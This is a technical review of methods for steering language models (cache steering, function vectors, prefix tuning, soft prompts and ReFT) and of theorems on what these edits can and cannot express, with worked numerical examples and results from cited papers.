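Researchers used cache steering to make small models reason step by step, with vectors computed from prompts whose worked examples either included reasoning or left it out. With greedy decoding, where the model always picks the most probable token, cache steering scored higher than a repeated edit in 19 of 24 combinations of model and benchmark. On GSM8K, it scored higher in only three of six comparisons. These results do not show that editing one position is better than editing many, because cache steering acted in every layer while the repeated edit acted in only one.

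The single cache edit had a lasting effect, increasing the average length of Llama-3.1-8B's answers from 156 to 297 tokens. The edited cache and the text already generated may both have contributed. In a separate test of reasoning styles, a vector built from analogies made every answer begin with "Just like", and that opening could keep an analogy going without further influence from the edited cache.

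Belitsky and colleagues argue that a repeated edit compounds across layers and tokens, which can push the model too far, and that a single cache edit avoids this. The cached entries do stay fixed, but some compounding remains, because a later token that attends to an edited entry in one layer carries the change into the next layer, where it attends to another edited entry. In the style test, half of the outputs from one vector repeated the word "Strategy:" in a loop, which the researchers say may be due to oversteering.

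*Knowledge Packs* (2026) steers by editing only the cached values, leaving the keys unchanged. Steering through the cache can therefore work by changing what later tokens receive from a cached entry, without first making them attend to it more. In both models tested, editing the middle third of the layers was enough to produce the full effect.

### Does the choice of position matter?

Few experiments have varied position alone. Turner and colleagues found that activation addition steered more strongly at later prompt positions than at the front, but that editing the very last one reliably broke the syntax of the output. They suggest that an edit there prevents the model from integrating the added vector through its usual attention processing. This is plausible for the next token, because the edited state affects it through the direct route, while an earlier edit can reach it only through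 attention. But the explanation can't apply to all last-token edits, since function vectors and ReFT both work at that position.

Belitsky and colleagues report that cache steering usually worked best at the same kind of token the vectors were extracted from, such as the newline that opens the assistant's turn. The token's role in the prompt mattered more than its exact position. Neither group gives scores for these comparisons. Huang and colleagues do give scores for ReFT edits at random positions, which kept most of the gain.

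### One layer against all remaining layers

A steering vector might work by recreating the hidden state that the model would reach on its own when doing the task. Shih and colleagues tested this idea at the last prompt token. Each prompt gave ten examples of a task, such as English words with their Spanish translations, followed by a new word. They ran the model on a shuffled version of the prompt, in which the examples had the wrong answers, and edited only the activation at the last token.

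The reference edit replaces the final token's state with the state from the correct prompt, at a chosen layer and every later layer. An edit's gain is how much it raises the log-probability of the right answer relative to a fixed wrong one. The table gives the gain of each of the other edits as a fraction of the reference edit's gain, averaged over 64 prompts per model.

| Edit at the final prompt token | Qwen2.5-7B, past tense | Llama-3.1-8B, Spanish |
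|---|---|---|
| Correct-prompt state, all remaining layers | 1 | 1 |
| Correct-prompt state, one layer | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Function vector, one layer | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Function vector at natural size, one layer | 0.007 | 0.017 |

Replacing the state at one layer gave less than 2% of the reference gain. A function vector added once, at the same layer and token, gave a much larger gain, but it was 77 times as long as the typical difference between the shuffled and correct states in Qwen, and 26 times as long in Llama. Shrinking the vector to the length of that difference removed almost all of its effect. The vector therefore did not work by restoring the model's usual state at that layer.

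The function vector succeeds by editing one layer, so the 2% figure does not show that single-layer edits are weak in general. The reference also has an advantage on the first answer token, because it replaces the state after the last layer. That state alone determines the token's probabilities, so the reference substitutes the correct prompt's prediction.

The choice of layer probably explains much of the failure. The single replacement was at layer 7 in Qwen and layer 8 in Llama, below the attention heads the researchers used to build the function vectors. The copied state may have contained little about the task that early, and the higher layers could still attend to the shuffled examples at earlier positions. Shih and colleagues note that the information could lie at other tokens or form in later layers. They also tested only one task and one layer per model, chosen because steering worked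 well there.

The researchers also followed the vector up the direct route by adding it at its usual layer and subtracting it at a higher one. They tested 14 vectors across four tasks. The task-specific effect disappeared unless they delayed the subtraction until layers 22 to 24 in Qwen or 18 to 25 in Llama. The layers in between had not turned the edit into a change that would last without the vector.

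The function vector's direction mattered in Llama, where no other vector of the same length scored nearly as high. In Qwen, a vector built for a different task scored 0.665, higher than the intended vector's 0.544.

Shih and colleagues also tried a function vector on the first version of their puzzle. It produced the intended next state in 64% of cases, compared with 80% for the direct edit of the recorded bit. Yet the two edits changed the hidden state in quite different directions, with a median cosine similarity of 0.25 (1 would mean the same direction).

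## What can the added tokens of prefix tuning change?

Prefix tuning adds virtual tokens before the prompt and, unlike the edits described so far, leaves the prompt's own states and cache entries in place. *Prefix-Tuning* (Li and Liang, 2021) proposed the method for text generation as an alternative to fine-tuning that trains far fewer parameters.

Each virtual token consists of one learned key and one learned value in every layer. It doesn't correspond to a word, and no layer computes it. Instead, the software loads $m$ learned entries into the key-value cache before the model processes the first real token. As in ReFT, the model's weights stay frozen during training. Only the prefix is trained. Li and Liang found that training the entries directly was unstable, so they used an auxiliary network to produce them and discarded it after training.

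In GPT-2 Medium, each virtual token has a key and a value of 1,024 numbers in each of the 24 layers, or 49,152 numbers in total. To turn tables of restaurant facts into sentences, Li and Liang trained about 250,000 numbers, which is enough for five virtual tokens and less than 0.1% of the model's size. The prefix scored 69.7 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human-written references, and full fine-tuning scored 68.2. On news summaries with the model BART, even a larger prefix scored slightly lower than fine-tuning on ROUGE-L, another overlap measure (36.05 against 37.25).

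### How a prefix enters attention

Take one attention block and a real token at position $i$. Its query gives the real tokens the scores $s_{ij}$, as before, and gives the virtual tokens the scores $s^*_{ir}$ for $r = 1, \dots, m$. The virtual tokens have values $u^*_r$. The softmax now divides by a total over both groups, so the output of the block is

$$a_i^* = \frac{\sum_{r} e^{s^*_{ir}} u^*_r + \sum_{j \le i} e^{s_{ij}} u_j}{\sum_{r} e^{s^*_{ir}} + \sum_{j \le i} e^{s_{ij}}} .$$

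Let $\lambda_i$ be the share of attention that goes to the prefix, and let $\pi_i$ be the mixture of prefix values that the token receives:

$$\lambda_i = \frac{\sum_{r} e^{s^*_{ir}}}{\sum_{r} e^{s^*_{ir}} + \sum_{j \le i} e^{s_{ij}}}, \qquad \pi_i = \frac{\sum_{r} e^{s^*_{ir}} u^*_r}{\sum_{r} e^{s^*_{ir}}} .$$

The second sum in the numerator of $a_i^*$ is the original output $a_i$ multiplied by its old denominator. Substituting gives

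$$a_i^* = (1-\lambda_i)\,a_i + \lambda_i\,\pi_i .$$

*When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2023) derives the same formula. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reuses it, but its printed definition of the prefix weights omits the real tokens from the denominator. Taken literally, that definition would make $\lambda_i$ equal to one for every input.

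Suppose the three words of "The sky is" have the values 4, 8 and 0, and two virtual tokens have the values 0 and 4. The weights in the table are exponentiated scores.

| Query at | Weights on the words | Weights on the prefix | $a_i$ | $\pi_i$ | $\lambda_i$ | $a_i^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sky" | 2, 2 | 0.5, 0.5 | 6 | 2 | 0.2 | 5.2 |
| "is" | 1, 2, 1 | 3, 1 | 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 3 |

The prefix is the same in both rows, but it gets a fifth of the attention at "sky" and half at "is" because the two queries differ. A fixed prefix can therefore affect some positions more than others. At "is", the prefix reduces the shares of the three words from 25%, 50% and 25% to 12.5%, 25% and 12.5%, so "sky" still gets twice as much as "The".

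$\lambda_i$ tends to shrink as the text grows, as does the attention share of a single edited token. The table below gives $\lambda_i$ for ten virtual tokens. In the middle column all scores are equal, and in the right-hand column each virtual token's score is 3 higher than each real token's.

| Real tokens so far | $\lambda$ with equal scores | $\lambda$ with a lead of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 95% |
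| 100 | 9.1% | 67% |
| 1,000 | 1.0% | 17% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 2.0% |

Training can raise the virtual tokens' attention scores to compensate, but scores high enough for a long input are too high for a short one. For ten virtual tokens to receive half the attention after 10,000 real tokens, each needs 1,000 times the weight of a real token. After only ten real tokens, the same prefix would receive 99.9% of the attention.

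### What mattered in the original experiments

Li and Liang found that longer prefixes raised test scores up to about 200 virtual tokens for summarization and ten for describing tables, after which scores dropped slightly. The training loss kept falling beyond those lengths, which suggests overfitting.

They also tried learning only the input embeddings of the virtual tokens, known as soft prompting or prompt tuning, and letting the frozen model compute the keys and values in the layers above. In a third variant, infix tuning, the learned entries are still in every layer but sit between the input and the output. The table gives BLEU scores on the restaurant task, where the full prefix scored 69.7.

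| Variant | 1 virtual token | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings only | 48.1 | 62.2 | 61.9 |
| Infix | 67.9 | 67.2 | 66.7 |

Li and Liang attribute the infix's lower scores to its position after the input, which lets it change only the hidden states of the output, while a prefix can change those of both the input and the output. An edit at the last prompt token has the same limit. The infix scored only about two or three points below the prefix here, a much smaller drop than from learning only embeddings. These results come from one fairly easy task with a 2019 model, but they suggest that learning entries in every layer mattered more than their position in the sequence.

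### Can a prefix change what the model attends to?

According to the formula, a prefix multiplies the attention that position $i$ gives to every real token by the same factor, $1-\lambda_i$. The ratio between the attention weights of any two real tokens therefore stays the same, as it did for "sky" and "The". Petrov and colleagues present this as a basic limit. If one word attends most strongly to another, no prefix in that layer can make it attend more strongly to a third. The prefix can only scale down the layer's original attention output and add $\lambda_i \pi_i$. The vector $\pi_i$ is constant when there is a single virtual token. With $m$ virtual tokens, it can vary with the query, but only within the space that their $m$ values span.

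In one experiment, a small transformer with one layer and one attention head learned to sort ten digits in ascending order with 91% accuracy. Full fine-tuning then taught it to sort them in descending order with 85% accuracy, while tuning a prefix of one virtual token gave 0%. The original model attended to the smallest digits first, and the prefix could not reverse that order.

Prefixes did much better at selecting a skill the model already had. Petrov and colleagues trained another one-layer model on four tasks at once: sorting up, sorting down, adding one to each digit and adding two. Nothing in the input identified the task, so the model got each one right about a quarter of the time. A single virtual token raised accuracy on the chosen task to between 90% and 98%. Their explanation is that the attention block computes all four answers in parallel, and the added vector determines which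 one the MLP uses.

In a deeper model trained on the same four tasks, a prefix of twelve virtual tokens learned to combine two of them, sorting in ascending order and then adding one, with 93% accuracy. The prefix reached 1% on a task that was new to the model, replacing each digit with the number of times it occurs. In a four-layer version, rank-one LoRA updates to the MLPs learned this counting task with 92% accuracy, while a prefix with the same number of parameters scored 0%.

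The limit on relative attention applies only within one layer, for given inputs to that layer. Petrov and colleagues also show that a prefix in one layer can change the attention pattern in the next, because the added vector changes the next layer's queries and keys. For example, suppose the next layer scores two states by their dot product, ignoring the MLP and the residual stream, and the first layer's outputs are $(1, 2)$ at "The", $(2, 0)$ at "sky" and $(1, 0)$ at "is". Then "is" gives "The" a score of 1 and "sky" a score of 2. A prefix with $\lambda = 0.5$ at all three positions and $\pi = (0, 4)$ changes the outputs to $(0.5, 3)$, $(1, 2)$ and $(0.5, 2)$. This reverses the order of the scores, which are now 6.25 for "The" and 4.5 for "sky".

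*PrefixMemory-Tuning* disputes the claim that prefix tuning performs poorly on modern models because of fixed attention patterns. The researchers trained prefixes for LLaMA2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, fed each model one text from each of two datasets, and extracted the last layer's attention weights. After they removed the weights on the virtual tokens and rescaled the rest to sum to one, the attention pattern differed markedly from the untuned model's.

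Petrov and colleagues analyze this same quantity, relative attention among real tokens, but their theorem holds the layer's input fixed, and their check on LLaMA looked at the first layer, where the input really is unchanged. By the last layer, the prefixes in all the earlier layers have altered the states that the queries and keys are computed from. The two findings are compatible because a prefix cannot reorder attention in its own layer but can, in a deep model, reorder it in later ones. Petrov and colleagues therefore overstated their result when they concluded that a prefix cannot modify what a head attends to, at least for heads above the first layer.

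A second measurement in *PrefixMemory-Tuning* is weaker evidence. It compares the tuned model's hidden states at layer 18 with those of the untuned model, using a similarity score that is 1 for a perfect match. The score was 0.88 with 16 virtual tokens, 0.82 with 32 and 0.80 with 64, compared with 0.998 for LoRA. The paper treats this measurement as a close approximation of the change in attention patterns. But the formula shows that a prefix changes a block's output even when the relative attention stays the same, so hidden states could differ this much without any reordering of attention.

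### Does the trade-off explain the poor scores?

*PrefixMemory-Tuning* blames the competition inside the softmax instead. If the prefix is long compared with the input, it drowns the input out, and if the input is long, the prefix has little effect. The proposed remedy takes the prefix out of the softmax and replaces it with a learned matrix $M$:

$$a_i^* = a_i + M^\top \phi(q_i) ,$$

where $\phi$ is a fixed nonlinear function. The original output keeps its full weight, and the added term does not shrink as the text grows.

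With one training example per class, LLaMA2-7B-Chat labelled emotions in Reddit comments with 5.6% accuracy after prefix tuning, 36.2% after LoRA and 45.2% with the new method. On Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the scores were 21.2%, 26.8% and 37.3%. Prefix tuning also scored lowest of the three on two other classification tasks with both models.

The trade-off follows from the formula, but these results do not establish that it caused the failures. The new method removes the competition and also adds capacity. For LLaMA2-7B-Chat, it trains 16.9 million parameters, while 32 virtual tokens amount to about 8.4 million numbers, and the new method's added term can point in many more directions. The similarity measurements varied the prefix length but not the input length. Training difficulties may also have contributed to the failures, because Li and Liang found that directly trained prefixes are very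 sensitive to the learning rate and starting values.

Trained prefixes also appear to use less than the formula allows. Petrov and colleagues found that attention was distributed over the virtual tokens in nearly the same way for every input, so $\pi_i$ barely varied. They suggest that each virtual token has two conflicting roles, attracting attention and supplying a useful value. The conflict arises in their version of the method because one learned vector produces both the key and the value. It should be weaker in Li and Liang's version, which stores the key and value separately.

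### Two examples that no prompt can fit

Some of these failures might come from poor training rather than from any limit on what a prefix can express. A theorem by Wang, Chauhan and colleagues (2023), in *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning*, rules that out for one small case. It concerns soft prompts on a transformer with a single layer, and inputs of two tokens that end in the same token:

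$$[x_1, x_0] \to y_1, \qquad [x_2, x_0] \to y_2 .$$

Here $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the required outputs at the last position. By the theorem, there are tokens and outputs for such a layer for which no soft prompt of any length produces both outputs exactly.

The λ formula explains why. Let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be the attention outputs at $x_0$ without a prompt, and let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be the attention outputs that the MLP would need in order to return $y_1$ and $y_2$. A prompt that works must satisfy

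$$(1-\lambda_1)\,a_1 + \lambda_1 \pi = z_1, \qquad (1-\lambda_2)\,a_2 + \lambda_2 \pi = z_2 .$$

Both equations contain the same $\pi$, because the query comes from $x_0$ in both cases and the prompt does not change. Only $\lambda$ can differ. Now take these vectors:

| | First input | Second input |
|---|---|---|
| Attention output without a prompt | $a_1 = (0, 0, 1, 0)$ | $a_2 = (0, 0, 0, 1)$ |
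| Attention output needed | $z_1 = (1, 0, 0, 0)$ | $z_2 = (0, 1, 0, 0)$ |

In the first equation, the third entry of $\pi$ must be negative to cancel the 1 in $a_1$. In the second, it must be zero because the third entries of $a_2$ and $z_2$ are both zero. More virtual tokens do not help, since they still produce a single $\pi$. The argument doesn't depend on one vector supplying both key and value, so it also rules out a prefix with separately learned keys and values in a single layer.

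The theorem assumes that the MLP can produce the required outputs, that the query, key and value matrices have full rank, and that the states entering the MLP differ between the two inputs. It also assumes that the hidden state has enough dimensions for $a_1$ and $a_2$ to be perpendicular to each other and to all the attention outputs that would yield $y_1$ or $y_2$. Four dimensions are enough if the MLP never maps two different inputs to the same output. This is guaranteed when the product of its two matrices' spectral norms (the most each can stretch a vector) is below one.

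Changing the MLP solves the problem. The two inputs reach it as different vectors, $x_0 + a_1$ and $x_0 + a_2$, so an MLP with enough hidden units can map each to its own target. Wang and colleagues confirmed this with ten-dimensional tokens. Adding virtual tokens stopped reducing the error once there were enough of them, while a rank-two LoRA update to the MLP brought the error below $10^{-10}$.

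The comparison of parameter counts is less decisive. For some datasets of $n$ examples, with $n$ smaller than the dimension $d$, a soft prompt needs at least $n$ virtual tokens and so at least $nd$ parameters. LoRA can fit $n$ examples with a number of parameters that also grows in proportion to $nd$, so the two bounds do not prove that LoRA is more efficient.

The two-example theorem covers only one layer, and Wang and colleagues list extending it to several as an open problem. They prove a more limited result for deeper networks. If every attention block and every MLP has a Lipschitz constant below one, meaning that it always brings two different inputs closer together, then the prompt cannot make the network send different inputs to the same output. But their bound on the constant for attention grows with the size of the prompt vectors, so the guarantee no longer applies once those vectors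 are large enough. When they tuned a prompt for LLaMA-7B, its size did increase until the training loss levelled off.

### Why other theorems call prompts universal

Wang and colleagues also prove a result that seems to support the opposite conclusion: there is a transformer that can approximate any sequence-to-sequence function that does not change too abruptly, given a suitable soft prompt for that function. They round the inputs and outputs to a grid, which leaves a finite number of possible functions, and build a network that contains all of them, so the prompt only has to select one.

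*Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2024) shows that a much smaller network is enough. With a suitable prefix, a single attention head can approximate any continuous function on a sphere, given one input token. Each virtual token stores the function's value near one point, and the softmax averages the values stored near the query. In the λ formula, the prefix takes nearly all the attention, and $\pi_i$ becomes a lookup table indexed by the query.

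The required prefix could be extremely long. The paper's upper bound on the required length grows as $\epsilon^{-(10+14m+4m^2)}$, where $\epsilon$ is the permitted error and $m$ is now the dimension of the sphere, which must be at least eight. At $m = 8$ the exponent is 378, so halving the error multiplies the bound by about $10^{114}$. Shorter prefixes may work, but the bound does not guarantee that a prefix of practical length will.

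These theorems are consistent with the one about two examples. A universality theorem shows that some network exists for which every function has a prompt, while the two-example theorem shows that, for a given network, there is a task for which no prompt works. The inputs differ too. The single head reads one input token, so different inputs have different queries and can look up different values. In the two-example theorem, the final query is always the same, and $\pi$ cannot depend on the context. To handle whole sequences, Petrov and colleagues need a network whose depth grows with the length of the sequence.

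Both of these universality proofs use weights chosen for the purpose. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (Hsu and Lai, 2026) shows that this is unnecessary, because a single attention layer with random, untrained weights can approximate any function from a broad smooth class. Hsu and Lai compute the soft prompt by solving linear equations. The network then acts as a classical kernel estimator, which predicts by averaging stored examples near the query. The number of virtual tokens, their size and the width of the layer trade off against one another.

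Even when a proof shows that the right prompt exists, ordinary training may not find it. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) trained prefixes on a randomly initialised GPT-2 and did barely better than always guessing the most common label. That network was deeper and its task was linguistic, so the experiment does not test Hsu and Lai's construction, but it shows how far trained prefixes can fall short of constructed ones.

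Results on pretrained models also suggest limits. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) studies a network pretrained to predict flips of coins whose bias could be anything between zero and one. In the new task, the coin has one of only two possible biases. A prompt made of flips works like extra observations, which concentrate probability around one bias, whereas the new task requires splitting it between two. Soft prompts led to better predictions than prompts of ordinary tokens, but they did not overcome this limit. Tuning the weights is more flexible because it can change how the network updates its state with each new flip.

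*Ask, and it shall be given* proves that one finite transformer can compute any computable function if it receives the right hard prompt, meaning a prompt made of ordinary tokens. Again, this result is about a network that someone could build. *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025) shows that the network's design matters, since replacing the activation function in the first feed-forward layer greatly reduces the paper's upper bound on the number of prompt tokens needed.

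Petrov and colleagues seem to have softened their claim. In one version of the abstract of *When do prompting and prefix-tuning work?*, they call prefix tuning "strictly less expressive" than full fine-tuning, but in the April 2024 version they call it "potentially less expressive". The softer wording is easier to defend because what a prefix can do depends heavily on the network it is added to.

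### ReFT on a fixed template

ReFT edits the hidden states of real tokens instead of adding virtual tokens, but its prefix edits can have a similar effect when every prompt opens with the same template. Suppose the template has at least $p$ tokens and ReFT edits the first $p$ positions. In a causal model, the states $h_i$ at those positions are the same for every input, so the edited states $\Phi(h_i)$ are too, as are the keys and values that higher layers compute from them. The edit therefore replaces one fixed set of cache entries with another.

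The λ formula therefore applies, with the template tokens as the prefix. For a token after the template, $a_i$ is now attention over the other tokens after the template, and $\pi_i$ is the mixture of template values. In the first layer above the lowest edit, a prefix edit can change $\lambda_i$ and $\pi_i$ but not the relative attention among the tokens after the template. In later layers it can change that relative attention too, as an ordinary prefix can.

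ReFT still has less freedom here than prefix tuning. Prefix tuning adds entries and learns each key and value separately, whereas ReFT changes entries that the model already uses. A rank-$r$ edit can move each state in only $r$ directions, and the key and value both come from the same edited state. Making the edit depend on the hidden state gains nothing at these positions, because the state at each one is the same for every prompt. A learned constant vector for each position and layer, within the same $r$ directions, would work just as well. After training, one could compute the edited entries once, store them and load them with every prompt, with no editing code for the prefix.

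In the LLaMA experiments in *ReFT*, this equivalence holds at a prefix position if and only if all of a task's prompts have the same tokens up to and including that position. The instruction-following test had only five prefix positions, so all its prefix edits would be constant if its prompts shared their first five tokens. If the prompts opened with the user's question, the edited states would vary with the question. The equivalence does not cover the GLUE experiments, because RoBERTa is not a causal model. It also does not cover the memorization test, which edited only the last prompt token.

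Suffix edits do not correspond to a fixed set of cache entries, because suffix tokens attend to the question before them. Even when a template ends every prompt with the same tokens, their states and the cache entries computed from them differ from one prompt to the next.

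## Why can no fixed weights reproduce an edit at the last prompt token?

An edit at the last prompt token depends on where the prompt ends, and the tokens alone do not show that. For example, a user may have typed all four words of "The sky is blue", or typed three and let the model generate the fourth. The network processes the same four tokens in both cases, but with $P = \{n\}$, the software edits the state at "blue" in the first case and the state at "is" in the second.

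### The prompt-boundary argument

In a causal model, each hidden state is a function of the tokens up to its own position. With weights $\theta$,

$$h_i^{(l)} = F_\theta^{(l)}(x_1, \dots, x_i).$$

The prompt length $n$ does not appear in this formula. After the edited layer, the edited model has state $\Phi(h_3)$ at "is" for the prompt "The sky is", but $h_3$ for "The sky is blue". A model with new weights, whether from LoRA at any rank or full fine-tuning, has the same state at "is" for both prompts, so it cannot match both unless $\Phi$ leaves $h_3$ unchanged. Position encodings do not help, because "is" is at position 3 in both prompts. Even if $i$ could be computed exactly from the hidden state, $n$ could not.

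Different states can lead to the same predictions, so ruling out matching outputs requires a separate argument. Let $p_n(\cdot \mid t)$ be the edited model's next-token probabilities after the string $t$ when the first $n$ tokens of $t$ were the prompt. A model with fixed weights has only one set of probabilities, $q(\cdot \mid t)$, for each string. If $p_n$ and $p_m$ differ for some string that can arise with either prompt length, $q$ cannot match both. This argument doesn't rely on causality or any other property of transformers, so it holds for fixed-weight models of any size or architecture whose only input is the token string.

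The training objective in *ReFT* contains the probabilities $p_\Phi(y_i \mid x y_{<i})$, where $x$ is the prompt and $y$ the answer. These probabilities depend on both the combined string and where $x$ stops and $y$ begins, but the notation doesn't show the second dependence.

In a small example, three tokens enter a layer with the states 2, 4 and 6. The edit doubles the last prompt state, and the next layer replaces each state with the average of the states so far.

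| Prompt | Generated | States after the edit | Average at the third position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4, 6 | 4, 4, 6 | 14/3 |
| 2, 4 | 6 | 2, 8, 6 | 16/3 |
| 2, 4, 6 | – | 2, 4, 12 | 6 |

Every row has the same string, so any fixed weights give the same number at the third position in every row. The number that best fits the last two rows is 17/3, which is off by 1/3 in each.

The same reasoning gives a minimum error for probabilities. If the edited model gives "blue" a probability of 80% with one boundary and 40% with the other, every choice of weights misses at least one of them by at least 20 percentage points. Training a model to imitate the edited one usually brings its probability closer to the more frequent case, because the log-loss weights each case by its frequency. If the first boundary occurs nine times out of ten, the probability that minimizes the loss is $0.9 \times 80\% +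 0.1 \times 40\% = 76\%$, which is 4 points off in the common case and 36 in the rare one. The average error can therefore be small when one boundary dominates the data.

The argument requires that the string can arise both ways. It can under ordinary sampling, because a softmax gives every token a nonzero probability. Under greedy decoding, the model might never continue "The sky is" with "blue", in which case that string creates no conflict.

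Other edits have the same problem whenever their positions depend on $n$. A repeated edit, which acts at the last prompt token and every token after it, gives $(2 + 8 + 12)/3 = 22/3$ for the second row of the table and 6 for the third. The output argument does not apply to a moving edit, which doubles only the newest state at each step. This edit gives 6 in both rows, and its predictions depend only on the string. Still, no fixed weights can match its states, because the state at a position changes back as soon as the next token arrives.

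Prefix edits depend on the boundary only when prompts are short. If every prompt has at least $p + s$ tokens, the prefix positions are always 1 to $p$. ReFT edits fewer prefix positions in shorter prompts, so those positions depend on $n$.

*ReFT* was therefore right that weight-based methods cannot match an edit at the last prompt token, but the reason is narrower than the one it gives. Although weights can use word order, they cannot locate the end of the prompt when the input does not mark it.

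### Positions that no weights can separate

The boundary argument is one case of a more general rule. Suppose position $i$ of one input and position $j$ of the same or another input have equal hidden states after layer $l$ under every choice of weights. Then no static weight change can reproduce an edit that makes those states differ. The rule also holds for next-token probabilities, which are equal whenever the final states are equal.

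Even if two inputs produce equal states under the current weights, other weights could still treat them differently. For example, the averaging layer above gives 4 at the last position of both [2, 6] and [4, 4], but new attention weights that favor larger states would give them different values.

In a prompt that repeats one token, such as "the the the", the hidden states at all positions can be equal under all weights. This requires a model with no start token, ordinary softmax, and rotary or other relative position encodings. Rotary encodings rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, so scores vary with the distance between tokens. Other relative encodings add a distance term to the score. Both change the attention scores without directly changing the hidden states.

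All copies of the token therefore enter the first layer with the same state and get the same value vector $u$. The attention output at position $i$ is

$$a_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, u = u \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} = u .$$

Distance can change the individual attention shares, but they still add up to one, so the MLP receives the same input at every position and returns the same output. The states are therefore also equal when they enter the second layer, and the same argument applies to each later layer. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) gives this proof by induction for rotary and other relative encodings, and for models with no position encoding.

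On such a prompt, even an edit at the first position is out of reach. Adding $v$ there should shift the $n$ states by $v, 0, \dots, 0$, but fixed weights can only shift them all by the same vector $c$. The squared error is

$$\|v - c\|^2 + (n-1)\|c\|^2 ,$$

which is smallest at $c = v/n$, where it equals $(1 - 1/n)\|v\|^2$. On a prompt of 100 tokens, the best the weights can do is to add 1% of $v$ everywhere, which leaves 99% of the squared error.

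*Your Transformer May Not be as Powerful as You Expect* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses nearly the same calculation to show that transformers with relative position encodings are not universal approximators. The target function returns $2M$ at the first position and zero elsewhere. For any $M$, such a transformer has an error greater than $M$ on an input of identical tokens, whatever its depth and width.

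The predictions also fail to match. In the averaging example, if the prompt's states are 2, 2 and 2 and the edit adds 3 at the first position, the averages become 5, 3.5 and 3. The edited model can therefore make different predictions after one, two and three copies, while fixed weights give the same prediction after any number of copies.

Measurements on real models agree with the proof. In most language models, the first token receives a large share of attention even when it carries little meaning, a pattern called an attention sink. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* counted the attention heads in which the first token received more than 30% of the attention on average.

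| Model | Position encoding | Natural text | One repeated token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | Learned vector per position | 77.00% | 62.28% |
| Mistral-7B | Rotary | 97.49% | 0.00% |
| LLaMA2-7B | Rotary | 92.47% | 0.00% |
| LLaMA3-8B | Rotary | 99.02% | 0.00% |

GPT2-XL adds a different vector to the embedding at each position, so its repeated tokens already differ before the first layer. The other three models no longer treat the first token differently from the rest.

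*Attention Needs to Focus* (Fu, Song et al., 2026) reports the lengths of query vectors in Qwen3-4B. They ranged only from 1.462 to 1.465 across fifteen copies of the word "sink", but from 1.46 at the first word to 8.20 in a sentence that began "Once upon a time". Each copy of "sink" therefore resembled a first token. The small differences between the copies are probably rounding errors. Equal lengths alone would not prove that the vectors are equal, but the induction argument does.

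A later review, *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025), states more broadly that models with relative encodings cannot distinguish absolute positions. Luo and colleagues' proof supports this only for inputs made of identical tokens. On ordinary text, the states differ from position to position, and it may be possible for weights to extract position from them.

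### What breaks the repeated-token case

Adding a start token removes the exact equality. If a start token with state 8 precedes the copies with state 2, the averages at the first three copies are 5, 4 and 3.5. Weights can in principle produce different outputs at these positions, but the differences between the averages shrink as more copies follow, and the average after 100 copies is 2.06.

Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) prove the general version in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*. When a fixed set of tokens precedes the copies, the state at the last copy converges to the state the token would have alone only as the number of copies goes to infinity. In LLaMA-2, they saw the output of the first attention layer approach this limit within 500 repetitions. Inputs to such models usually begin with a start token, so the exact counterexample requires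 running them in an unusual way.

Absolute position vectors also remove the equality, because they make the initial states differ. According to *Are Transformers universal approximators of sequence-to-sequence functions?* (2019), transformers with trainable absolute position vectors can approximate any continuous function from sequences to sequences on a bounded domain. They still cannot reproduce an edit at the last prompt token, because that edit is not a function of the sequence. The same sequence needs different outputs depending on where the prompt ends.

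Some recent models break the equality through the softmax itself. They add a learned term $e^\beta$ to its denominator, which acts like an extra token that absorbs attention. As *Heads of Security* (2026) explains, the model discards this extra share before it multiplies the others by the value vectors, and does not rescale them. The shares of the real tokens then add up to less than one:

$$\sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} = \frac{\sum_{j \le i} e^{s_{ij}}}{e^\beta + \sum_{j \le i} e^{s_{ij}}} .$$

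Each additional copy of a repeated token adds a positive term to the sum, so the total rises with $i$. If every score equals $\beta$, the totals at the first three positions are 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4. A value of 6 then gives attention outputs of 3, 4 and 4.5, so the positions differ from the first layer onward.

*Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) traces this design to off-by-one attention, a 2023 proposal that adds a fixed constant to the denominator. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), both open-weight models learn a separate term for each attention head. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) names MiMo-V2-Flash as another model with such a term.

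In the gpt-oss models, every other attention layer covers a window of only 128 tokens. The total stops rising in those layers once the window is full, but keeps rising in the others. Fu and colleagues found that GPT-OSS, unlike Llama 2 and BLOOM, kept its attention sink on repeated tokens, and they attribute this to the learned term.

This also fits Luo and colleagues' condition for universal approximation, which is that attention must be able to assign each position a different total, whatever the input. With rotary encodings, setting $W_Q = 0$ gives the totals $i/(i + e^\beta)$, which are all different. Luo and colleagues proposed satisfying the condition another way, by multiplying the attention shares by learned factors that depend on distance. On synthetic tasks, including one in which the model had to identify positions, this version succeeded where the other relative encodings they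 tested failed.

### The limit on one affine patch

Even when every position has a different state, a simple change to the weights may be unable to act at some positions and leave the others alone. *Why Steering Works* writes local fine-tuning, LoRA and steering as one formula for the change in an activation:

$$\Delta h = m_1 \Delta W\, h_i + m_2 \Delta b .$$

With fixed coefficients $m_1$ and $m_2$, the change is the same affine function of the state at every position. To leave the unedited positions unchanged, $\Delta W$ and $\Delta b$ would have to make this function zero at each of their states.

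In general this fails. Let $\delta(h) = Ah + c$ be an affine patch on states of length $d$, and suppose it is zero at $d+1$ affinely independent states $h_0, \dots, h_d$. Affine independence means that the $d$ differences $h_k - h_0$ point in linearly independent directions, so they span the whole space. For each of them,

$$A(h_k - h_0) = \delta(h_k) - \delta(h_0) = 0 .$$

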